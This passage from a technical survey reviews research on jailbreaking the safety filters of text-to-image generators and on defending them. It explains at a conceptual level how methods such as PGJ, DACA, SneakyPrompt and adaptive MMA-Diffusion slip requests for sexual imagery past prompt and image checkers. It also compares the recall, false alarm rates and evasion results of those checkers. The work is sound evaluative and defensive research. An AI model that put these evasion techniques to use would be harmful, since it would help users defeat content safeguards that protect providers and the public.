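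Sim(P(δ), P(θ)) ≈ 1 and Sim(S(δ), S(θ)) ≪ 1

PGJ needs no access to the image service or to any image model while it prepares the prompt, but it does need a language model that will do the rewriting. When *RISE* (2026) repeated the method, GPT-4 refused the task, and PGJ had no success on DALL·E 3 with a substitute language model.

In the original tests, Huang and colleagues used 200 prompts for each of five kinds of prohibited content. On DALL·E 2, 57% of the pornographic prompts passed, compared with at least 98% in every other category. On DALL·E 3, 60.5% of the pornographic prompts passed. The paper calls these attack success rates, but it counts only whether a prompt passed the filter. All five methods compared reached 100% on SDXL, perhaps because there was no effective filter, so that result is also hard to interpret.

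PGJ's successes are also hard to count, because a picture of a lamp that looks like the moon is still a picture of a lamp, and a provider might not object to it. For sexual images, a judge has to decide whether the picture is explicit or only suggests something explicit.

### What each method needs and what it leaves behind

The access a method needs also determines how a provider might notice it. SneakyPrompt leaves a series of refused queries. The other three methods send nothing to the service until the attacker submits the finished prompt, so the provider has to recognise that prompt.

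One way to do this is to measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text seems to a language model. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to word i after reading the words before it. (In practice, models count word fragments.) If every word had a probability of 1/200, the perplexity would be 200. Nonsense has a high perplexity, because the model can hardly predict the next fragment.

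Huang and colleagues measured perplexity and preparation time for all four methods on 100 prompts:

| Method | Access needed to prepare a prompt | Queries to the service during preparation | Typical trace in the prompt | Perplexity | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Replies from the service and a local text encoder | Yes | A few made-up words | 882 | 278 seconds |
| MMA-Diffusion | Weights of an open model | No | Mostly nonsense | 6,474 | 1,810 seconds |
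| DACA | A language model | No | Long, fluent text | 36 | 65 seconds |
| PGJ | A language model | No | Short, fairly natural text | 185 | 5.5 seconds |

Huang and colleagues attribute DACA's low figure to the length of its prompts, so it doesn't show that the prompts look ordinary. Some exceeded 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments), when a typical request had a few dozen. The length was also a practical weakness, as DACA's success rate was 2% on a service that accepted only 256 tokens.

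Harmful prompts can be detected even when they are fluent and contain no nonsense. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether prompts were harmful, it missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of PGJ's rewrites.

An attacker who prepares a prompt without contacting the service gets no feedback, so a prompt that works on a stand-in model may fail on the real target. Li and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using more than one stand-in filter. Their method had an average attack success rate of 29.2% or 33.3% on six test systems, depending on which image classifier was used to assess the results. This was about 8 to 12 percentage points higher than the strongest older method, but most attempts still failed.

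### Defences and their costs

Yang and colleagues suggest that a filter could compare each word with the prohibited concepts separately, instead of classifying the sentence as a whole. A made-up word whose embedding is close to a prohibited concept would then stand out. They expect this to stop SneakyPrompt, but they didn't test it. It would probably produce more false positives, because "breast" in a recipe is hard to distinguish from "breast" in a sexual prompt without context. It also wouldn't help much against DACA, which avoids objectionable words.

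A simpler measure is to refuse words that appear in no dictionary. This would catch most of what SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion produce, but it would also refuse misspellings, unusual surnames, invented brand names and perhaps whole prompts in languages that the dictionary doesn't cover. A provider could avoid some of these refusals by limiting perplexity instead, but many people write image prompts as loose lists of keywords, to which a language model may also assign a low probability. Neither measure stops an attacker who uses real words in fluent sentences.

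It is therefore hard to repair a filter by adding PGJ's replacement phrases to a blocklist. Huang and colleagues point out that these phrases are ordinary descriptions of ordinary things. If the service that bans the moon also blocked "lamp", it would stop one way of getting a moon but also reject every request for a picture of a living room with a lamp.

Developers can also train a filter on the adversarial prompts that researchers find. This at least closes the known gaps and makes published prompts less useful to others. But developers have to keep retraining, because each version of the filter has a new boundary, and Yang and colleagues expect attackers to find new prompts on its permitted side. Developers also have to check that each round of training hasn't made the filter more likely to block harmless requests.

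Another defence against long rewrites is to summarise a prompt before checking it. A summary might bring back the plain request that DACA had spread over many sentences. Deng and Chen tried this and found that more than 95% of the summarised prompts still passed. *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) rates summarisation more highly and proposes it as a defence against DACA. Each summary requires an additional run of a language model, and Deng and Chen warn that an attacker could get around summarisation by entering the description one sentence at a time. A shorter limit on prompts would take less computation, but it would also affect people who write long, detailed descriptions for legitimate reasons.

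Deng and Chen also propose checking the finished image, where the prompt's wording no longer matters. This takes more time and computation than checking the prompt. SneakyPrompt's results suggest that even a weak image checker helps somewhat, because a prompt that passes once may fail when reused. But all the image checkers in that test let through nearly everything on a first search, so adding one would mainly make reusing a successful prompt less reliable.

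The most demanding proposal, which Rando and colleagues had also made, is to leave sexual images out of the generator's training data. Only the model's developer can do this, and it may require expensive retraining. Yang and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem completely, since a person could still describe the prohibited picture using things the model does know.

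## Filters that read the prompt: word lists, classifiers and language models

SneakyPrompt, DACA and the other attacks work well against some kinds of prompt checker and badly against others. The four common kinds are blocklists, small trained classifiers, commercial moderation services, and language models that judge the prompt against a written policy. Jin and colleagues tested examples of all four on the same 15,750 prompts, of which 10,000 were benign, 3,750 harmful and 2,000 adversarial.

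The benign prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts real users wrote for Stable Diffusion. The adversarial ones came from MMA-Diffusion, which uses an open model to optimise mostly nonsensical text. Some of these were unchanged, and others were "sanitised" versions without non-dictionary words. Five annotators labelled the 3,750 harmful prompts, of which only 521 were sexual. The rest concerned hate, disinformation, copyright and other topics, so the recall for all prohibited prompts doesn't measure recall for sexual content alone.

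| Prompt checker | Recall, all prohibited | Recall, sexual | Recall, adversarial | Recall, adversarial (sanitised) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 30.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 1.6% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 86.9% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 14.6% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 75.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 2.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa classifier | 40.7% | 68.3% | 79.1% | 77.3% | 1.1% |
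| Microsoft Azure | 32.4% | 45.9% | 63.0% | 58.0% | 0.2% |
| Google | 75.9% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 76.8% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 69.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 89.8% | 98.5% | 87.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 84.3% | 97.1% | 84.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 87.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 86.2% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 28.7% |

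### Blocklists

A blocklist refuses any prompt that contains a term on a stored list. The check takes about a millisecond and needs no training, and the operator can ban a new term by typing it in. The list in this test caught only about 30% of sexual prompts. That was still better than its result on most other kinds, such as prompts about illegal activities (8.1%), probably because sexual vocabulary is more distinctive.

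A longer word list catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) tested a list of 578 terms on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A language model had written each harmful prompt to contain a listed term, yet the list classified only 80.5% of all the prompts correctly. If it caught every harmful prompt, it must have wrongly blocked about 39% of the harmless ones. The program also looked for the terms inside longer words, so a ban on "cat" would have blocked "catalogue" and "cathedral". A list of 145 other terms was more accurate, at 89.5%.

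When a language model replaced the listed terms with words of similar meaning, accuracy fell to 54.9% for the long list and 48.2% for the short one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is prohibited and blocks the prompt if that probability exceeds a threshold. The three classifiers that Jin and colleagues tested are based on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, or on smaller relatives of it. Developers train such a model further on prompts that people have labelled as permitted or prohibited. The resulting classifier can recognise synonyms missing from a word list and takes only a few hundredths of a second per prompt. It is weakest on content that its training examples didn't cover. For instance, the DistilRoBERTa classifier caught 68.3% of the sexual prompts but 2.7% of those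 about illegal activities.

All three classifiers caught a larger share of the adversarial prompts than of the plainly worded sexual ones, while the word list caught a smaller share. MMA-Diffusion avoids a list of sensitive words, so a word list has little to match. But its prompts look unlike anything an ordinary user would type, and many of the remaining words probably still have sexual associations. When the non-dictionary words were removed, recall fell by 2 to 4 percentage points for the classifiers and by about 11 for GPT-4o-mini, so those words explain only part of the detection.

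The adversarial prompts also make the classifiers look better overall, since they account for 2,000 of the 5,750 prohibited prompts. The DistilBERT classifier's recall is 63.5% on all the prohibited prompts, but works out to only about 46% on the 3,750 that aren't adversarial.

High recall on MMA-Diffusion's prompts is weaker evidence of a good filter than it seems, for two reasons. First, the attack optimised these prompts for early versions of Stable Diffusion. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on a newer safeguard, reports that on each of five more recent generators, fewer than 26% of the images from these prompts were pornographic, as judged by a vision-language model. A filter that catches such a prompt has therefore often blocked one that would have failed anyway. Second, as *AEIOU* points out, a defence that resists one family of attacks may not resist another. GPT-4o-mini caught 98.5% of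 MMA-Diffusion's original prompts but fewer than half of DACA's fluent rewrites.

A classifier's false positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the test uses. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the NSFW Text Classifier on captions of ordinary photographs from two research collections. It blocked 29% of the captions in one and 35% in the other, at least about twice its rate on DiffusionDB prompts.

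### Commercial moderation services

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer text moderation as an online service. The customer sends each prompt to the provider's servers and receives a verdict or a set of scores. The service usually runs another trained classifier, but the customer can't inspect it, and the provider can change it at any time.

In Jin and colleagues' test, the services from Microsoft and OpenAI flagged very few benign prompts, 24 and 14 of the 10,000, but missed more than half of the prohibited ones, partly because the test included kinds of content they weren't built to detect. OpenAI's service looks for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, according to *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024). In Jin and colleagues' test, it caught 69.7% of the sexual prompts, but only 15.6% of those with disinformation and 5.1% of those that infringed copyright.

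OpenAI's low recall also comes from its threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prohibited prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's service had the highest AUROC of any checker in the test, 0.933, compared with 0.851 for GPT-4o-mini. Its scores ranked the prompts well, but its threshold let most of the prohibited ones pass. A customer who applied a lower threshold to the scores could catch more of them, but would also flag more permitted prompts.

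Qi and colleagues report much worse results for these services. OpenAI's let through 30% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, which agrees with Jin and colleagues' figure, but it also let through 91% of the sexual prompts from I2P, a widely used collection of 4,703 prompts from online communities. (The paper calls these attack success rates, but for filters it counts only whether the prompt passed.)

The 91% is hard to interpret because the labels in I2P are unreliable. Jin and colleagues' annotators reviewed the whole collection, judged 36% of it safe or irrelevant, and put only 122 prompts in the sexual category. Yang and colleagues had tested 200 "sexual-themed" prompts from I2P, so by the annotators' count at least 78 of them belonged in some other category. Some of the prompts that a service "missed" may therefore have been harmless.

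### Language models as judges

A general language model can check prompts without special training. The operator writes a policy, adds the user's prompt, and asks for a one-word answer. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a list of prohibited categories and required them to answer "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". In a second version, the policy also included example prompts for the categories.

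The main drawbacks of filtering prompts with a language model are the time and computing power it takes. Liu and colleagues measured 0.383 seconds per prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds for Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained for moderation. It flagged none of their 15,750 prompts, harmful or harmless, probably more because of a problem with the set-up than because of the model's ability.

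GPT-4o had the highest recall in the test but also blocked more than half of the benign prompts. The policy may be the reason, since it prohibited far more than sexual content, including copyrighted artwork, famous characters and references to famous people, and Stable Diffusion's users often name an artist or a celebrity. GPT-4o may have applied these rules more strictly than the annotators did. With the examples, its false positive rate fell to 28.7%, but its recall on sexual prompts also fell, from 92.5% to 86.2%.

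Language models are better than word lists at recognising requests that avoid obvious terms, but fluently rewritten prompts still get past them, as PGJ's results against GPT-4o showed.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with more capable models, so these figures are out of date as a measure of what a language model can catch. More recently, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, used established text moderation tools to confirm that their test prompts were harmful. This was an easier task, because the prompts described the harmful content openly, whereas an attacker would disguise it to pass a filter.

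### The same filters on ordinary traffic

Precision falls sharply when few prompts are prohibited, as the earlier example of GPT-4o-mini showed. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts are prohibited, and the other filters have the same recall and false positive rates as in the test, the results are:

| Prompt checker | Prohibited prompts caught (of 100) | Permitted prompts wrongly blocked (of 9,900) | Precision |
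|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 16 | 153 | 9% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63 | 220 | 22% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 44 | 14 | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 77 | 661 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 5,426 | 2% |

GPT-4o catches 14 more prohibited prompts than GPT-4o-mini with examples, but wrongly blocks 4,765 more permitted ones. No one could run a public service that refuses more than half of its users' requests. The word list wrongly blocks nearly ten prompts for each one it correctly stops, though it is often regarded as a crude but harmless first step. OpenAI's service would wrongly block very few prompts but would miss 56 of the 100 prohibited ones, which might be acceptable if a good image checker came after it.

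The real number of false alarms could be higher. According to the paper's supplement, Jin and colleagues chose benign prompts from DiffusionDB that the dataset's scores rated most harmless, but a public service also receives borderline requests, such as prompts about swimwear, medicine or classical sculpture.

Jin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a large language model generate training examples for a small classifier. The classifier would keep its speed and might learn some of the larger model's judgement.

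### Checking the embedding instead of the words

Three research groups have built detectors that use the generator's own text encoder, so the detectors receive the same embedding as the generator, including any changes an attacker has made to it.

Latent Guard, by Liu and colleagues, works like a blocklist that compares meanings instead of spellings. The operator supplies a list of concepts. The generator's encoder processes both the prompt and each concept, and a small additional network then weighs the words of the prompt by their relevance to the concept. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", it gives most of the weight to the last word. The result is one vector for the concept, h_c, and one for the prompt as it relates to that concept, h_p,c. The prompt passes if

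1 − cos(h_c, h_p,c) ≥ γ for every concept c on the list

where γ is the threshold. The much higher threshold in *Not Safe for All* must belong to a version with a different scale.

To train the network, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts that contained a prohibited concept, and then a harmless version of each, such as "a man gets kissed". Training moves a concept's vector closer to those of prompts that contain it and further from those of harmless prompts, including the rewritten ones. Without the rewritten prompts, the AUROC on prompts with synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, not much better than guessing. Training took about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

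The next table gives the accuracy on 145 concepts that were not in Latent Guard's training data. In the adversarial prompts, text optimised with MMA-Diffusion's method replaces the concept.

| Method | Prompt contains the listed term | Prompt contains a synonym | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Language model (7 billion parameters) | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
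| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The language model did better on the adversarial prompts, but Latent Guard added only about a millisecond per prompt with a list of 578 concepts. Latent Guard was also more accurate than the language model, at 80% to 87%, on prompts from three other attacks: SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. The last two look for prompts that still work on generators altered to be safer.

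Latent Guard depends heavily on its list. On an outside collection of prompts, its accuracy was 79.4% with the full list and 60.0% with a random half of it. Even the 79.4% is somewhat higher than an operator should expect, because the researchers adjusted the threshold for that collection, and an operator can't do that for prompts users haven't sent yet.

GuardT2I, by Yang and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on MMA-Diffusion, turns a prompt's embedding back into text. They trained a language model on 10 million image captions to reconstruct each caption from its embedding. The model returns an ordinary prompt almost unchanged, and it reproduced "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat" word for word. For an adversarial prompt, it returns a description of what the embedding represents. If a string of made-up words has an embedding close to that of "a cat on a sofa", the reconstruction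 will be something like that phrase.

GuardT2I then makes two checks. It searches the reconstruction for 25 prohibited words, and it measures how similar the reconstruction is to the original prompt. In the cat example, the prompt would fail the first check on a service that bans cats, because the reconstruction contains the word "cat". It would fail the second because the reconstruction doesn't match the made-up words. The similarity check alone performed almost as well as the two together. On four sets of prompts, the average AUROC was about 0.60 for the word check alone, 0.95 for the similarity check alone and 0.96 for both.

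The two checks and the reconstruction took 0.059 seconds, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 18 seconds to generate an image on the same hardware. The filter can run while the generator is working and stop it early. The filter also produces readable text, so a moderator can see why it blocked a prompt.

On six sets of adversarial prompts, GuardT2I had an average AUROC of 0.968, compared with about 0.91 for OpenAI's service. (The paper's text gives 98.36%, but in its table that is the result for P4D alone.) With thresholds set to catch 95% of the adversarial prompts, GuardT2I wrongly flagged 6.6% of normal prompts in the MMA-Diffusion test, compared with 40.2% for OpenAI's service. In the P4D test, however, GuardT2I wrongly flagged more normal prompts than OpenAI's service did, 41.7% compared with 25.4%.

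SafeGuider, by Qi and colleagues, is simpler. A text encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt, and the researchers found that the marker's embedding contains information from all the words before it. They trained a small three-layer network to classify prompts from this embedding alone. Their data consisted of 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 attack prompts from two collections, and they held back about a fifth of it for testing.

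SafeGuider let through at most 5.48% of the sexual prompts in any of six test sets, four of which came from sources it hadn't been trained on. With FLUX.1, a newer generator, the highest figure was 6.44%. SafeGuider wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless captions in one collection and 0.15% in another.

SafeGuider removes words from a flagged prompt until the remaining words score as safe but still resemble the original, and then generates an image from them instead of refusing the request. This helps users who word a harmless request badly, but it weakens the protection. The first step flagged about 95% of the sexual prompts from I2P, yet the finished images still contained about a sixth of the nudity that a detector had found without the defence. Refusing the flagged prompts would have left less. The full procedure also added about 12 seconds per prompt on average, almost all of it for rewriting.

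### Conflicting figures on false alarms

Qi and colleagues also tested GuardT2I, which blocked 73% of the harmless captions in one collection and 48% in the other. Yang and colleagues had set their threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. The two teams' results may differ because of the threshold or the captions, and Qi and colleagues were testing a competitor. But GuardT2I's design makes such errors likely, because it blocks any prompt that its language model can't reconstruct well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge false alarms on rare terms.

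SafeGuider's own low rate may not carry over to real users either. All the harmless texts in its training and testing were photo captions, which tend to be short, plain sentences. Many of the harmful ones were prompts written for image generators, which often include artists' names and lists of style keywords. The network may have partly learned to tell captions from prompts. Its results on I2P also suggest this, as it flagged 98.6% of the non-sexual part of the collection, although Jin and colleagues' annotators found more than a third of I2P safe or irrelevant. If SafeGuider's test prompts were typical of I2P, it must have flagged many harmless ones. A test on benign prompts from DiffusionDB would show how often it flags harmless prompts from real users.

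### Attackers who know the defence

All the results so far come from prompts that were not designed to get past these particular detectors. Once a detector is in use, attackers can adapt to it, especially if its code and weights are public.

Liu and colleagues did not test Latent Guard against an attacker who knew of it. They published its weights for research and warn that malicious users could use them to design attacks against it. They recommend using it as one of several layers, after a blocklist that takes little compute and before a filter on the finished image.

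Yang and colleagues did test GuardT2I in this way. They gave the attacker full knowledge of both the generator and the filter, and extended MMA-Diffusion to pursue two aims at once:

L = (1 − α) · L_generator + α · L_filter

The first term is small when the prompt's embedding is close to the prohibited request's embedding, and the second is small when the reconstruction resembles the prompt. The weight α balances the two terms.

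Evading the filter conflicted with producing a prohibited image. At the lowest weight on evasion, 33% of the 100 prompts got past GuardT2I, and 36% of those led to a prohibited image. At the highest weight, 71% got past, but only about 13% of those led to one. The overall success rate peaked at 16% at an intermediate weight, and at 24% when the search ran twice as long, about half an hour per prompt. By comparison, the researchers cite a success rate of more than 85% against Stable Diffusion's image checker. They used the same checker to decide which images were prohibited. It misses some sexual images, so the true success rates may be higher.

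Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on SafeGuider, starting from P4D's prompts. Without adaptation, 0.46% of the prompts succeeded, and the best adapted attack reached 1.84%. These percentages fit a set of 218 prompts, so the increase would be from one prompt to four. When the search aimed only at evasion, 7.34% got past the filter, but most of those no longer produced anything prohibited. The researchers could also pass the filter by replacing the marker's embedding directly, but no typed prompt would produce the altered embedding. Only someone running the model could make this change, and that person could remove the filter instead.

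These results are encouraging, because using the generator's own embedding seems to make it harder to evade the filter and still get the intended picture. But both defences were tested against attacks their own developers designed, and the developers adapted attacks that optimise strange text, the kind their detectors recognise best. Neither team tested an attacker who knows about the defence and writes fluent prompts. Both detectors performed worse on the human-written sexual prompts in I2P than on most machine-optimised ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal prompts, the attack success rate against GuardT2I was 26.4% on the I2P prompts and about 10% or less on the four optimised sets.

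GuardT2I's method may explain this. If a prompt asks for "a round white lamp in the night sky" in order to get a moon, its embedding represents a lamp in the night sky, and an accurate reconstruction will describe the same thing. The reconstruction contains no prohibited word and matches the prompt, so the prompt passes both checks.

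## Filters that inspect the finished image

An image checker examines the picture regardless of how the prompt was worded, so it has to recognise prohibited content in any style or setting that a generator can draw. Most image checkers detect exposed body parts, classify the picture's CLIP embedding, or use a vision-language model to compare the picture with a written policy.

### Detectors of exposed body parts

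NudeNet is free software that finds body parts in a picture. Its package page, notai-tech's *NudeNet*, lists 18 labels. Two are for faces and the rest for parts such as bellies, feet and breasts, mostly in a "covered" and an "exposed" version. For each part it finds, the program returns a label, a score and the coordinates of a box around the part. The operator chooses which labels to prohibit and how high the score must be. Write ℓ_j and s_j for the label and score of detection j, B for the set of prohibited labels and τ for the threshold. The checker blocks the picture if, for at least one j,

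ℓ_j ∈ B and s_j > τ

A swimwear shop could therefore allow bare bellies and still block bare breasts. But the labels don't describe acts or settings, so the detector can't distinguish a medical photograph from pornography if both show the same body parts. It may also pass a sexual picture in which everyone is dressed.

### Classifiers built on CLIP

Q16 and MultiHeaded use CLIP embeddings, as Stable Diffusion's safety checker does, but they learn from labelled images where to draw the line.

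Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting built Q16 to help researchers document their training data (*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, 2022). It is named after the question in a standard documentation form that asks whether the data contains anything offensive, insulting or threatening. They took their examples from pictures that 2,716 people had rated on a moral scale, using 962 with low ratings as inappropriate and 712 with high ratings as counterexamples.

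Q16 has two text embeddings, z₋ for inappropriate images and z₊ for the rest. They begin as the embeddings of ordinary sentences, and training then adjusts them while CLIP itself stays the same. For an image with embedding v, Q16 reports inappropriate content if

cos(v, z₋) > cos(v, z₊)

About 60 training images were enough for an accuracy above 90%, and 1,506 gave 96.3%, both measured on other pictures from the same collection.

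Comparing two similarities has an advantage over using a fixed threshold. In the simple model of prompt dilution, unrelated content at right angles to both vectors lowers both similarities by the same proportion, so the larger one stays larger. Real backgrounds are seldom so neutral, though, and a cheerful one might move the embedding towards z₊.

When Schramowski and his co-authors ran Q16 on ImageNet, a standard research collection of about 1.33 million images, it flagged 40,501. The most common subjects were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but it also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders. Flagging harmless images is acceptable if a person reviews the results, as they intended, and they advised against using Q16's results to remove images. An image service that used Q16 as a filter would block some harmless pictures of spiders and would need another filter for sexual content. Q16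 flagged some nudity in ImageNet, but in *UnsafeBench*, a comparison of image classifiers, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) concluded from Q16's training data that it doesn't cover sexual content. They say researchers commonly use it together with NudeNet.

*Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) introduced MultiHeaded, a filter made of five small classifiers that all receive the same CLIP embedding. Each covers one kind of content: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. Its developers can add a category by training another classifier. They trained MultiHeaded on images from text-to-image models, but used only 800, of which 48 were sexually explicit.

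### Vision-language models with a written policy

A vision-language model can check the image against rules supplied by the operator. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives an example set of rules for social media, with separate entries for explicit sexual content, suggestive content, sexual cartoons and non-sexual nudity (including art). An operator who wanted to allow classical sculpture could delete the last entry without retraining the model.

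General-purpose models such as GPT-4o can do this, and several research groups have trained smaller models for it. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) released *LlavaGuard*, a set of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Human experts gave each training image a safety rating and a category, and a vision-language model wrote the reasons for them. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *SafeVision*, which has one mode that returns only a label and another that also explains it.

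### Real and generated images

Developers trained many of these classifiers on pictures from the web, and Qu and colleagues tested whether they also worked on generated ones. They used 158 keywords for prohibited content to collect web images from LAION-5B, a very large public dataset, and AI-generated images from Lexica, an online gallery. Three of the researchers labelled the images and discarded those too unclear to judge. This left 10,146 images, of which 4,048 were unsafe in one of 11 categories. Because the searches targeted prohibited content, many of the safe images were probably borderline.

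The results are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall are equal, F1 has the same value, and if one is much lower, F1 stays close to the lower one. The scores for the sexual category were:

| Classifier | Type | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Trained from scratch | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| NSFW Detector | Built on CLIP | 0.783 | 0.678 |
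| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Built on CLIP | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | Built on CLIP | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | Vision-language model | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | Vision-language model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | Vision-language model | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The training data for NudeNet and NSFW Detector contained only real images, and both did worse on generated ones. MultiHeaded did better on generated images, as expected from its training data. NudeNet's low score is weak evidence about the software notai-tech now offers, because the test used an older version that classified the image as a whole.

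Stable Diffusion's checker may have scored lower because of how the test images were selected. Most of Lexica's images came from Stable Diffusion, and if some had already passed this checker, the test contained more of the images it misses than an unfiltered set would. Training data can't explain the lower score, since nobody trained the checker's thresholds on labelled images.

Qu and colleagues grouped the mistakes by content and found that the classifiers often missed nudity in an artistic style and grids of small pictures. To test whether style and layout caused the misses, they made artistic and grid versions of real images that the classifiers had detected. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid larger. The final test used only 17 original images, after the researchers removed those whose content had changed. They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether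 prohibited content is still prohibited when it looks like a painting, so whether some of the misses count as mistakes depends on the policy.

The labels are also uncertain. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so a classifier can't be expected to match the labels they disagreed on.

### Small perturbations

Qu and colleagues also took images that a classifier had judged correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, which is about 1% of the full range if the values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. Random noise of this size had almost no effect. They then used each classifier's internal calculations to find the changes that would mislead it most. After up to 100 small steps, the five conventional classifiers were right on at most 0.3% of the images, whether web or generated. LLaVA was still right on 71% of the web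 images and 59% of the generated ones, and InstructBLIP on 47% and 57%. The test excluded GPT-4V because its internals aren't public.

The paper's summary figures average the classifiers' accuracy under random noise with their accuracy under three targeted methods. On average, the conventional classifiers were right on 30% to 51% of the web images and 29% to 44% of the generated ones. Random noise makes up a quarter of the average, so the classifiers look more robust than they would be against a capable attacker.

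Such an attacker needs the classifier's weights and has to change the image before it reaches the checker. Someone who only types prompts into a hosted generator can't change the image in time, because it goes straight from the generator to the checker. The weakness matters more for services that let users upload pictures, for instance to edit them.

### A test with more kinds of prohibited content

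Jin and colleagues tested image checkers on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 prohibited images from ten generators. Human annotators reviewed all the images. The prohibited images covered all the harm categories in their benchmark, not just sexual content. The last column shows what precision would be if 1% of the images on a service were prohibited and the other rates stayed the same.

| Image checker | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1% prohibited |
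|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 6% |
| MultiHeaded | 53.5% | 4.2% | 11% |
| MultiHeaded, trained further | 54.7% | 5.8% | 9% |
| Microsoft Azure | 21.4% | 0.1% | 64% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0% | 0.3% | 12% |
| Llava Guard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 23% |

GPT-4o performed far better than the others, though it still missed about one prohibited image in seven. Its false positive rate was much lower than the 54.8% it had as a prompt checker in the same benchmark. Recognising a prohibited image is probably easier than predicting one from its prompt.

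The commercial services' low recall doesn't necessarily mean that they detect sexual images poorly. Sexual prompts made up about 14% of the prompt collection that Jin and colleagues drew from. If the images had the same mix, a checker that caught every sexual image and nothing else would have a recall of about 14%. Azure's 21% is therefore compatible with good detection of sexual images, though the test doesn't show whether Azure achieves that.

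OpenAI's 4% is harder to explain this way. The service's AUROC was 0.504, practically the same as guessing, so a different threshold wouldn't have helped. Its text version, however, had the highest AUROC of all the prompt checkers. The service may not cover most of these categories in images, or there may have been a mistake in the set-up. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a comparison of image generators, reversed the order found here. It relied mainly on a moderation service to classify images and treated MultiHeaded as second best.

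### Context shifts

Suppose again that a service bans cats. Its image checker might block a cat in an empty room but pass the same cat in a busy street market. Xie and colleagues call such a change in the harmless parts of a scene a context shift. Prompt dilution by hand was an early example. Xie and colleagues used generative AI tools to study the problem on a large scale.

The researchers produced 36,000 prohibited images in varied surroundings and ran several classifiers on them, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. Depending on the classifier, between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images passed. The researchers chose the images to explore this weakness, so these rates may not apply to a service's ordinary traffic. But they did not distort or disguise the images, and the classifiers included general vision-language models, which did best in the two comparisons above.

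GPT-4o doesn't compare one embedding with a fixed threshold, so the geometry of CLIP can't fully explain the result. But a vision-language model first converts the picture into embeddings, and a small detail may get lost in this step. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) suggests a similar problem in two other safety models, whose image encoders may have given them "blurred image evidence". One of these models reasoned in writing before it decided, but gave little attention to the image as it reasoned.

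Xie and colleagues also used the missed images to train a language model that rewrites prompts, which made misses up to six times as likely. The failures also occurred in commercial systems outside the main study, including newer image and video generators. In tests on DALL·E 3, rewriting plainly worded prompts raised the chance of getting a prohibited image from 0 to more than 50%. This figure describes the whole service, including its prompt checks and any other protections, so it doesn't show how much the image checker contributed.

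### Checking regions separately

Rando and colleagues suggested cutting an image into parts so that harmless surroundings couldn't lower the score of the prohibited part. NudeNet already works much like this, since it scores each box it detects separately. Its weakness in a crowded scene is low resolution. The standard model reduces a picture to 320 by 320 pixels, so a detail 64 pixels wide in a 1,024 by 1,024 picture shrinks to 20 pixels. A larger NudeNet model works at 640 by 640 and would keep the detail at 40 pixels, but it needs more computation.

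More checks also mean more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags a harmless region with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability that it wrongly flags an image with n regions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and nine regions, this is about 8.6%. The real increase may be smaller, because errors within one picture are probably not independent. An operator would still have to raise the threshold for each region to keep the overall rate down, which would reduce recall somewhat.

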